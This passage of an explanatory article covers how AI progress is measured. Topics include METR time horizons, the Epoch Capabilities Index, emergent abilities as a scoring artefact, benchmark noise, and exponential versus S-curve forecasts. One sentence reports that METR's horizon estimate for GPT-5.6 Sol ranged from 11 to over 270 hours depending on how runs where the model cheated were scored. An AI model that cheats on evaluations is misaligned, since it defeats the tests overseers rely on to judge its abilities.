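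A failure rate that falls during a task makes success on very long tasks more likely than the half-life model suggests, but it makes short tasks riskier because more of the failures come early. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, so the 10 minutes in the table becomes 37 seconds. The curve that METR uses fits slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain", even though a lot of useful work requires that reliability.

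It isn't certain that failure rates fall within a task, either. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can't establish this, however much data goes into them. The problem, which Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025, is that the curves combine tasks of different difficulty. Suppose a model has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It completes about 25% of all 4-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then give about 6% at 8 hours, but the model completes 12.5%, because nearly all of its successes at that length are on the easier tasks. The failure rate seems to fall, although it is constant within every task.

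Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within each task, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. Two successes at the shorter task are less likely than one at the longer task if the rate falls as the task goes on, and more likely if it rises. Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate in any model. In METR's older set of tasks, the five strongest models all showed signs of a rising rate. In the newer set, the result depended on whether METR had timed people on the tasks or estimated how long they would take.

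A rising rate would fit the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues observed. It could also mean that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for humans, and METR's data can't distinguish between the two explanations. Zhao's result depends on several assumptions that can't be verified from the data, including that separate attempts at a task are independent. It also doesn't make the table's 99% figures reliable as averages across METR's tasks, because those figures still depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks.

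### Leaps that come from the scoring rule

The formula pⁿ also played a part in an older dispute about whether AI models gain abilities suddenly. The dispute began in 2022 and concerned models far weaker than those of 2026, but the same mistake is easy to make with any new test.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and lists dozens of examples. On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then the score jumped. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, models did no better than chance until Google's PaLM reached 540 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted these jumps by extending the scores of the smaller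 models. That worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, and the test counts the answer only if every digit is right. If the model's accuracy per digit improves in equal steps, the two ways of scoring give very different results:

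| Accuracy per digit | Wrong digits per answer, on average | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A small test makes the change look even more sudden, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on 100 questions about nine times out of ten.

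Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models with two arithmetic tasks. When they counted only fully correct answers, the familiar jump appeared. When they scored the same answers by how many digits were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under the strict rule. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the examples, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave full marks if the model rated the correct option as the most likely and none otherwise. The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough score.

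Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument in 2022, when they warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were already assigning higher probability to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But they considered this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose between options.

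A sudden jump in the share of fully correct answers can matter even when partial credit shows smooth improvement. An invoice with nine correct digits out of ten is still wrong, so this strict score is the right measure of usefulness, and usefulness can increase quickly. Partial credit is better for predicting that increase, because the strict score can stay near zero while a model improves, then rise suddenly even if progress hasn't sped up.

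### The jumps that remain

Later experiments showed that the scoring rule doesn't explain everything. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes and compared them by training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two of general knowledge and two of mathematics, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold stayed the same when the researchers scored the knowledge tests on a continuous scale, using the probability that a model gave to the right option.

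Du and colleagues found a threshold in loss rather than in model size, and scores climbed gradually once models had passed it. Small models that had trained on enough text performed as well as larger ones with the same loss, which weakens the original definition of emergence as something that only large models have.

A flat score can also hide two trends that cancel out. If accuracy on the easy half of a test rises from 50% to 60% while accuracy on the hard half falls from 40% to 30%, the average stays at 45%. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty and found that as models grew, they at first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones. Performance on the easy questions then dipped and recovered, and the overall score began to rise sharply when that recovery started.

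Some researchers have looked for sudden changes during the training of a single model without using test scores. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked continuous measures of the text that small models produced, such as word length and vocabulary, and found abrupt shifts in several of them at the same time. These shifts are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring. But a shift in a small model's vocabulary is very different from a large model suddenly learning to do something useful or dangerous.

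The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that scoring rules explain some but not all of the reported jumps, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps reflect a real change in how a model works internally. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking new claims of a jump by replacing pass-or-fail scoring with a continuous score, separating easy tasks from hard ones, varying the wording of the questions, and looking for internal measures that change before the jump.

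### When a small gain means nothing

All of these comparisons depend on the gain being real, and on a small test it may be luck. GPQA Diamond, a widely used test of difficult science questions, has 198 questions, so two points is about four questions. If we treat the questions as a random sample, the standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 90%, this is 2.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about four points in each direction.

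Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise, because both tend to fail on the hardest ones. The comparison then depends only on the questions where their results differ. Suppose the new model solves eight questions that the old one missed, but misses four that the old one solved. It has gained two points, yet a fair coin flipped 12 times would produce a split at least that favourable about 19% of the time. If it had gained four questions and lost none, the gain would still be two points, but the probability would be 6%. Published scores rarely include these counts, so readers often can't tell the two cases apart.

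Error rates are especially uncertain when accuracy is close to 100%, where they seem most informative. A model that misses two of the 198 questions has an accuracy of 99%, but its true error rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 3.6%, or from almost three nines to less than one and a half. If their errors were independent, two models with accuracies of 98% and 99% would each need to answer about 1,200 questions before the gap between them exceeded twice its standard error.

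Adding questions to a benchmark doesn't help if the questions are faulty. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that companies had used for years to compare their models. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, a little over a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model could lose up to 16 points for correct work. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, so part of a high score could come from memory. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, which addressed errors in 42% of them.

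Faulty questions distort the error rate much more at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 3% of a test's questions, and a model gets no credit for answering them correctly. If its score rises from 95% to 96%, its errors appear to fall by a fifth, from five per hundred questions to four. But three of those errors come from the faulty questions, so its real mistakes have fallen by half, from two to one. It can't score above 97% unless it repeats the mistakes in the key, so a higher score would be a reason to suspect that it had seen the answers.

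Even a flawless test has a ceiling at 100%. Once several models answer everything correctly, the test can't rank them, and a flat line at the top of the chart could mean either that models have stopped improving or that they are improving faster than ever.

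## Why does task length grow exponentially while a capability index rises in a straight line?

METR and Epoch AI fit almost the same equation to AI test results, but METR publishes a length of time, while Epoch AI publishes a score that behaves like the logarithm of a length of time. METR's chart can therefore curve sharply upward while Epoch AI's rises in a straight line, even though both describe the same models. Whether capability itself grows exponentially is a separate question.

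### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used the same method but expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The shortest tasks are single steps in software work that take a programmer seconds, and the longest are whole projects.

METR times skilled people as they attempt the tasks and defines a task's length as the average time of the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler points out that this leaves out failed attempts, that some averages come from only a few people, and that METR has to estimate the length when nobody succeeded. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. An increase makes sense, because an attempt abandoned after six hours is evidence that the task is longer than the successful attempts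 suggest.

METR then runs each model on the same tasks, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. With natural logarithms, the equation is easier to read as odds:

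odds of success = (h/t)^β

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the odds are 1 to 1, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's first figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, imply that β was about 1. The odds are then simply the horizon divided by the length of the task. For a horizon of one hour, that gives:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
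|---|---|---|
| 7.5 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The two horizons are far apart when β is small. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes on the older set of tasks, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Its β was about 0.6. Its 50% horizon was almost five times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but its 80% horizon was less than twice as long.

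Fitting a single curve to short and long tasks can also make a model's horizon fall when it passes more of the short ones. Lewis's essay *General capability* (2026) reports that if METR's data is edited so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes all the short tasks it had failed, its horizon falls by about 25%. Those failures had made the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Suppose a model completes 60% of one-hour tasks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The horizon is two hours if the odds shrink by a factor of 1.5 with each doubling of task length, but only 1 hour and 17 minutes if they shrink by a factor of 3.

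The equation also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI rose fairly evenly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on a logarithmic chart.

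### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can complete and tasks that it can't, because the horizon lies between them. As Lee explains, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's limit was. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) adds that the results depend increasingly on choices in the analysis as models approach the limit of the hardest tasks in the set.

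A model with a β of 0.6 that completes half of all 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. If it completed 60% of them and β stayed the same, its horizon under the odds formula would be about 31 hours, nearly double. METR's set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a gain of ten percentage points on those tasks means completing about three more of them.

METR's task-length estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which equals a year and a half of progress if task length doubles every four months.

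METR added harder tasks in its November 2026 update, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the full title of their post that the capabilities in question "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. Others are more open-ended, including judgement tasks on which models did worse than people. Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is still doubling about every 3.6 months.

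Longer tasks are harder to time. Ten attempts at a week-long task take ten weeks of skilled work, and some of the people will fail or give up. METR therefore has to rely more on estimated lengths as horizons grow. If its estimates are accurate for one-day tasks but double the true length for one-week tasks, the horizon will seem to grow faster than it does.

### How Epoch AI calculates its index

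The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't use human times. Epoch AI calculates it from the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, and assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The curve σ, here the same logistic curve that METR uses, is called the link function because it links the gap between capability and difficulty to a score. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark scores 50%. One unit more capability gives 73%, two units more give 88%, and one unit less gives 27%.

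Epoch AI starts with only the scores and looks for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce them. This lets it compare models that have never been tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model Y scores 88%, which puts Y two units ahead. On a hard benchmark, Y scores 27% and model Z scores 50%, which puts Z one unit ahead of Y. Z is then three units ahead of X, and the hard benchmark is three units harder than the easy one.

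Real scores don't fit together so neatly, and Lewis notes that the typical model has results on only a minority of the benchmarks. Psychologists have far more data for a similar calculation, because a good ability test for people may have hundreds of questions that thousands of people have answered.

The index has no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every C and every D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the difference between C and D counts. Multiplying every C and D by ten and dividing every α by ten also leaves them unchanged. Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7 and now gives it 150, because it changed the scale. IQ scores are also on a scale set by convention, with psychologists choosing 100 as the average.

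Whether one gain is larger than another depends on the link function, even after Epoch AI has chosen a zero and a unit. The table compares a rise from 50% to 73% with a rise from 88% to 98% on the same benchmark, using three link functions that statisticians commonly use for such data.

| Link function | Gain from 50% to 73% | Gain from 88% to 98% | Second gain relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
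| Logistic | 0.99 | 1.90 | 1.9 times |
| Normal (probit) | 0.61 | 0.88 | 1.4 times |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.61 | about the same |

If the model made these two gains in successive years, progress would be speeding up on the first two curves and steady on the third. The scores alone don't show which curve is right. Epoch AI might fit them about as well with a different curve.

Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly small problem for the index as a whole, since other curves would change the gaps between neighbouring models but leave the overall trend much the same. As evidence, he replaced each model's score with its rank, which discards the size of the gaps. The ranks had a correlation of about 0.97 with the original scores, and the chart looked similar. This similarity is also a reason for caution, because ranks are a bad measure of speed. If a company releases ten small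 upgrades instead of one large one, the best model climbs ten places instead of one, although it ends up equally good.

Lewis is more worried that the benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers write new ones to distinguish between the models of their day. If progress is slowing but each new benchmark covers a narrower range of ability than the last, a small improvement raises the score as much as a large one used to. Epoch AI's calculation can detect this by giving the new benchmarks a higher α, but only if all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Lewis doubts that real benchmarks are so alike, and without that assumption the scores establish little more than the order of the models.

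The index also depends on the mix of subjects its benchmarks cover. If researchers add many difficult coding benchmarks, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise above the earlier trend, partly because the index now gives coding more weight.

### Elo ratings

Chess ratings come from nearly the same equation. If players A and B have Elo ratings of S_A and S_B,

P(A wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/400))

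which is a logistic curve applied to the gap between two ratings. Replace the opponent with a test question and the opponent's rating with the question's difficulty, and the result is the simplest version of the model behind the ECI, in which α is the same everywhere. A given gain in capability then multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every question, as a given gain in rating does against every opponent. In the ECI, α differs between benchmarks, so the same gain multiplies the odds by more on some benchmarks than on others.

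Even with equal values of α, the units would measure only success at answering benchmark questions, and answering maths questions, for example, is just one part of being good at maths. This limitation hardly matters for chess, because being good at chess mostly consists of winning games. But odds can be misleading in chess too. The best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning have no upper limit, yet few players would call them infinitely better at chess.

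### Two charts of the same thing

METR's equation and Epoch AI's have the same form. METR's log h corresponds to C, the capability of the model, and log t corresponds to D, the difficulty of the test.

| | METR's time horizon | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to pass | Individual tasks | Whole benchmarks |
| Where the difficulty comes from | Time that people need | Scores of other AI models |
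| Ability in the equation | log h | C |
| Slope | One for each model | One for each benchmark |
| Published number | h | C |

The last row explains most of the difference between the charts. If METR published log h, its trend would be close to a straight line, and if Epoch AI published 2^C, its trend would curve upwards.

The share of METR's tasks that each model completes doesn't look exponential either. Lewis found that it rises roughly in a straight line over time, with a steeper line since about 2024, and that each doubling of the horizon goes with a gain of about 6 percentage points. This follows from how the tasks' lengths are spread out. Suppose a set contains equal numbers of tasks that take 1 to 2 minutes, 2 to 4 minutes, 4 to 8 minutes, and so on. Each time a model's horizon doubles, the model masters roughly one more group, so its score rises by the same amount. At 6 points per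 group, the whole set would cover 16 or 17 doublings, enough to go from one second to about 29 hours, which is roughly the range of METR's tasks.

The largest jumps in time horizon also look modest in the raw scores. In METR's corrected calculation, the horizon is 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That is an increase of 1.3 doublings, which by Lewis's rule is about 8 percentage points, or about 18 tasks in a set of 228.

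The two measures agree in practice as well as in form. Naam reports a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, about five ECI points go with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Suppose a model has an index score of 140 and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and that the best score then rises by 15 points a year. That is three doublings a year, or one every four months:

| Year | Index score | 80% horizon | Index points gained | Time gained |
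|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 15 minutes | | |
| 1 | 155 | 2 hours | 15 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 2 | 170 | 16 hours | 15 | 14 hours |
| 3 | 185 | 128 hours | 15 | 112 hours |

The observed pace is close to this. The Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, and a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. By the five-point rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at Epoch AI's pace and every 3.7 months at OpenAI's. METR's November figure was 3.6 months. The match is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods and models, and the rule is approximate. If a doubling took six points instead of five, Epoch AI's pace would imply 5.1 months.

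Naam also says that Epoch AI designed the ECI to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. The equation includes neither dates nor task lengths, so it doesn't reflect exponential growth by itself. A steady rise in the index means the best models' log-odds of passing a typical benchmark are rising steadily. The link to exponential growth in task length comes from the observed correlation between the two measures, and nobody knows whether that correlation will hold for models far beyond those METR has tested.

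The two measures are also less independent than they look, because both rely heavily on coding and reasoning tests. Lewis suspects that a change in the tests may explain part of the speed-up that both show in 2024.

### Is a model with twice the horizon twice as capable?

Lewis argues against treating the horizon as an amount of capability, because doing so leads to a result Lewis considers absurd. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, has a horizon 426 minutes longer. If capability were proportional to horizon, Opus 4.6 would be almost two and a half times as capable as Opus 4.5, and that one upgrade would count for more than all earlier progress in AI since the first computers.

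He admits that the example is unusually favourable to his case. Opus 4.6 was above the trend, its horizon is very uncertain, and on the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as everything before it. But his objection applies to other models too, because any quantity that doubles gains as much as it did in its entire history up to that point. The step from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before Opus 4.1, on both the 50% and 80% horizons. If capability were proportional to the horizon, a doubling every four months would mean that AI matched all its previous progress three times a year. Anyone who thinks that description is wrong has to reject the proportionality.

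Some writers treat growth in task length as growth in capability without comment. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) start from METR's 80% horizons, with a doubling time of seven months, and conclude that AI systems are becoming more than three times as capable each year. By 2030, they expect AI to be about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. They add that the trend may or may not apply to real-world tasks.

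The arithmetic behind "5,000 times more capable" is correct, but the data measure task length. GPT-4's 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes, and 5,000 times that is about 290 hours, or seven working weeks. A system that could complete seven-week projects half the time would be a very big change from GPT-4. METR could test that prediction, but it couldn't test "5,000 times more capable." By Naam's rule, the same forecast is a rise of about 61 ECI points, which sounds far less dramatic.

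O'Neill and colleagues also cite a framework that scores AI systems on ten areas of human thinking. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, about twice as much. In the same paper, their forecast from task lengths implies that GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4. Choosing between these figures requires deciding what a unit of capability is.

### Does human time exaggerate difficulty?

Lewis has an explanation for why horizons grow exponentially even if capability doesn't. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task depends on its difficulty roughly like this:

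time = 10^(difficulty − ability)

Each extra unit of difficulty then multiplies the time by ten. Similarly, each dial added to a combination lock lengthens the lock by the same amount but multiplies the time needed to try every combination by ten. If AI systems master tasks of steadily increasing difficulty, METR will observe an exponential trend in task length because the time people need grows exponentially with difficulty.

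Research on human performance gives this some support. The times people take on tasks ranging from simple reactions to whole online tests usually follow a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms form a bell curve. Differences in ability also tend to multiply the time needed by a constant factor. METR's data look similar. Times for the same task vary between people by multiples, and METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its contractors at tasks from maintaining METR's code.

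A task's length therefore depends on who does it. Someone who reads Russian fluently may need two minutes for a page that takes a beginner with a dictionary two hours. If METR had timed people who were twice as fast at everything, all its horizons would be half as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

Defenders of the time horizon can reply that hours are a real unit with a true zero. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a model that can take over longer tasks can replace larger pieces of paid work. Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that human expert time is the most useful way to make benchmark results intuitive. She also shows how easily it yields a testable forecast. When the best horizon was about five hours, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In November, METR reported a horizon of a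 working week, about twice that. Readers can understand that miss without knowing statistics, but they could not understand a miss of five ECI points that way.

METR also found the exponential trend in its data rather than building it into the method. Human time predicts fairly well which tasks a model will fail, as Lewis accepts, but this wasn't guaranteed, because METR measured the human times separately from the AI results. If AI systems had failed at random on short and long tasks alike, β would have been close to zero and there would be no horizon. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is an exception, which shows that the relationship is an observation that can fail over part of the range.

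These replies show that task length has grown exponentially, which Lewis doesn't dispute, but not that doubling the length doubles the capability. The argument from hourly pay comes closest, because it gives a reason to care about hours in particular. But if a model can do one-hour tasks, a customer can give it forty of them, and a single forty-hour task is worth more than those forty only if the customer can't split it into one-hour pieces.

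Lewis's formula doesn't prove the opposite, either. It needs a scale on which equal steps represent equal increases in difficulty, and such a scale is as hard to find for difficulty as for capability. Researchers could define difficulty as the logarithm of human time, but then the formula would be true by definition. Lewis regards the choice between the two descriptions as a matter of interpretation, since the same data fit both. He grants that human intuition may be wrong. People hear a tenfold increase in the power of a sound as a modest step in loudness, and they may judge ability in the same compressed way.

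If so, the compression applies to people too. Someone who says that AI has become 100 times more capable because its tasks are 100 times longer should also say that a child who grows up to be a mathematician becomes thousands of times more capable, since the mathematician's problems would take the child thousands of times as long as sums do. On that scale, the best experts are so far above average ones that an AI system could be 1,000 times as capable as the average physicist and still be nowhere near discovering general relativity. The larger multiples are legitimate if they are used consistently, but they are much less informative about what such a system could do.

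Scientists once had a similar problem with temperature. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently as they warm up, so temperature intervals that were equal on a mercury thermometer were unequal on an alcohol one. Physicists solved this by improving their instruments and their theory of heat together. Lewis thinks AI research might manage something similar but has a harder job. The mercury and alcohol scales nearly matched, whereas one AI measure grows exponentially and another in a straight line. Physicists could also check their thermometers against the freezing and boiling points of water, and AI researchers have few such fixed points. In the meantime, he recommends replacing questions about general capability with narrower ones. For example, to find out whether AI is making cyberattacks worse, researchers can count incidents and look at the price of insurance against them, neither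 of which requires a scale of AI capability.

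## Can the data tell an exponential from an S-curve or a change of pace?

Nobody can tell an S-curve from an exponential by its early part alone, because the two are almost identical there. The most common S-curve, the logistic curve, has the formula

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and m is the date of the inflection point, when y is at half its ceiling and rising fastest. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator is too small to matter, and the formula reduces to K · e^(r(t − m)), which is an exponential. At any moment, that exponential is 1/(1 − y/K) times as high as the S-curve. When the S-curve is at 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is only 11% higher. At 25% it is a third higher, and at the inflection point it is twice as high. With METR's usual error of a factor of about two, one measurement can't show that growth is levelling off until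 roughly the inflection point. A series of models can show it sooner, provided their errors don't all lean the same way.

It is also hard to estimate an S-curve's ceiling from its early part. For example, two S-curves might both start at 1 and at first almost double every period, but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000. After six periods they are at 60 and 64. After twelve they are at about 800 and 2,900, while pure doubling would have reached 4,096.

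### Curves that run past 100%

A percentage score has little room to double, as GDPval's win rate showed. Even from 12%, it can double only about three times.

*Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a blog post from March 2026, examines four charts by Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, who had fitted exponential curves to benchmark scores. On GPQA Diamond, the curve reached 100% at the end of 2025, and Mollick's chart continued it as a flat line. The curve was also higher than the scores of each of the latest eight models. On GDPval, the curve doubled every 237 days and stood at 87% on 5 March, so it would pass 100% around 21 April. It fitted the data closely, but there were only five data points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, no model had reached 40% and the curve would not reach 100% until early 2027, but the post argues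 that a straight line would fit about as well.

The post is right about the curves, but it then treats the flattening scores as evidence that AI itself is improving more slowly. That doesn't follow, because any percentage score has to flatten near 100%. Epoch AI's equation predicts an S-shaped score when capability rises in a straight line.

### An inflection point in June 2025

Task length has no built-in ceiling, so an S-curve in task length would be more informative than one in a metric that has a ceiling. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for one in METR's older results. They fitted a logistic curve with three adjustable numbers to the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.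 METR had also tried an S-curve in its original paper, but found an inflection point far in the future.

The new curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes against METR's horizons, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The comparison is unfair to METR, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, because they chose their curve to minimize errors in minutes, while METR minimized errors in the logarithm of the horizon. An error of 5 minutes is trivial for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, but it is almost as long as GPT-4's horizon. A fit in minutes therefore depends mostly on the few most recent models.

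A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The record-setting models released within about two months of June 2025 had horizons of 94 to 138 minutes, so a curve with its inflection point then must have a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the data, was already above that range. METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes on the older tasks, though with a very wide error margin. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with an estimated 12 hours, and even the bottom of its error range, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first among S-curves that people announced too early, ahead of solar power forecasts that repeatedly showed growth leveling off and United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates flattening out.

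Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which reasoning multiplies the abilities of the underlying language model:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

For models that don't reason before they answer, the reasoning term is zero. Both abilities depend only on the release date, and the researchers tried three kinds of curve to describe how. They call these curves link functions, a term that means something different in the Epoch Capabilities Index.

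| Curve | Average miss |
|---|---|
| S-curves for base and reasoning | 14 minutes |
| Splines (flexible curves made of joined pieces) | 23 minutes |
| Exponentials for base and reasoning | 54 minutes |
| METR's single exponential | 18 minutes |
| The single S-curve | 5 minutes |

The S-curves fit best of the three, which Ge and colleagues take as support for their view. But the version with two exponentials becomes a single exponential like METR's when γ₂ is zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well as METR's. It fits much worse because the researchers fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks, then judged it by its errors in minutes. The table is therefore weak evidence about which shape is right. The S-curve version also has six adjustable numbers for 15 AI models, at most seven of which can reason, and the researchers did not test it on AI models left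 out of the fit.

In this model, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was predicted to reach its own on 6 June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off. Extending METR's old trend from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a time horizon of a little over six hours for that date. Claude Opus 4.6 had about twice that five months earlier, and by November METR was reporting a time horizon of about a working week. Both forecasts were too low, and the one that levelled off missed by more.

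The failure of these curves doesn't rule out a later ceiling. Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. Their conference version, *Position*, was more assertive, replacing the question in the title with a denial.

Their more general point has held up better. If each new technique follows its own S-curve, growth can look exponential as long as new techniques keep arriving. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, where propellers, turbojets and ramjets each improved until they reached their limits, and no successor to the ramjet came. We can't tell from a fitted curve whether research will produce another advance as important as reasoning.

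*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves, including one that levels off, to METR's newer results. All four fit about equally well, so the past data do little to narrow down the future trend.

| Growth in task length | Average forecast for a one-month horizon | Average forecast for a 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
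| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter from METR replied that the measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and expected an exponential or a slightly faster curve to fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models, but the four shapes still fitted about equally well.

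### The starting date

A true exponential has the same doubling time whenever you start measuring. In METR's results of January 2026, the doubling time falls by more than half as the starting date moves forward:

| Models released since | Doubling time, new tasks | Doubling time, older tasks | Growth per year, new tasks | Implied horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times | 22 hours |
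| 2023 | 131 days | 165 days | 6.9 times | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 109 days | 17 times | about 120 hours |

The last column extends each trend from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025. In the first row, METR used old measurements for pre-2023 models because it had not retested them.

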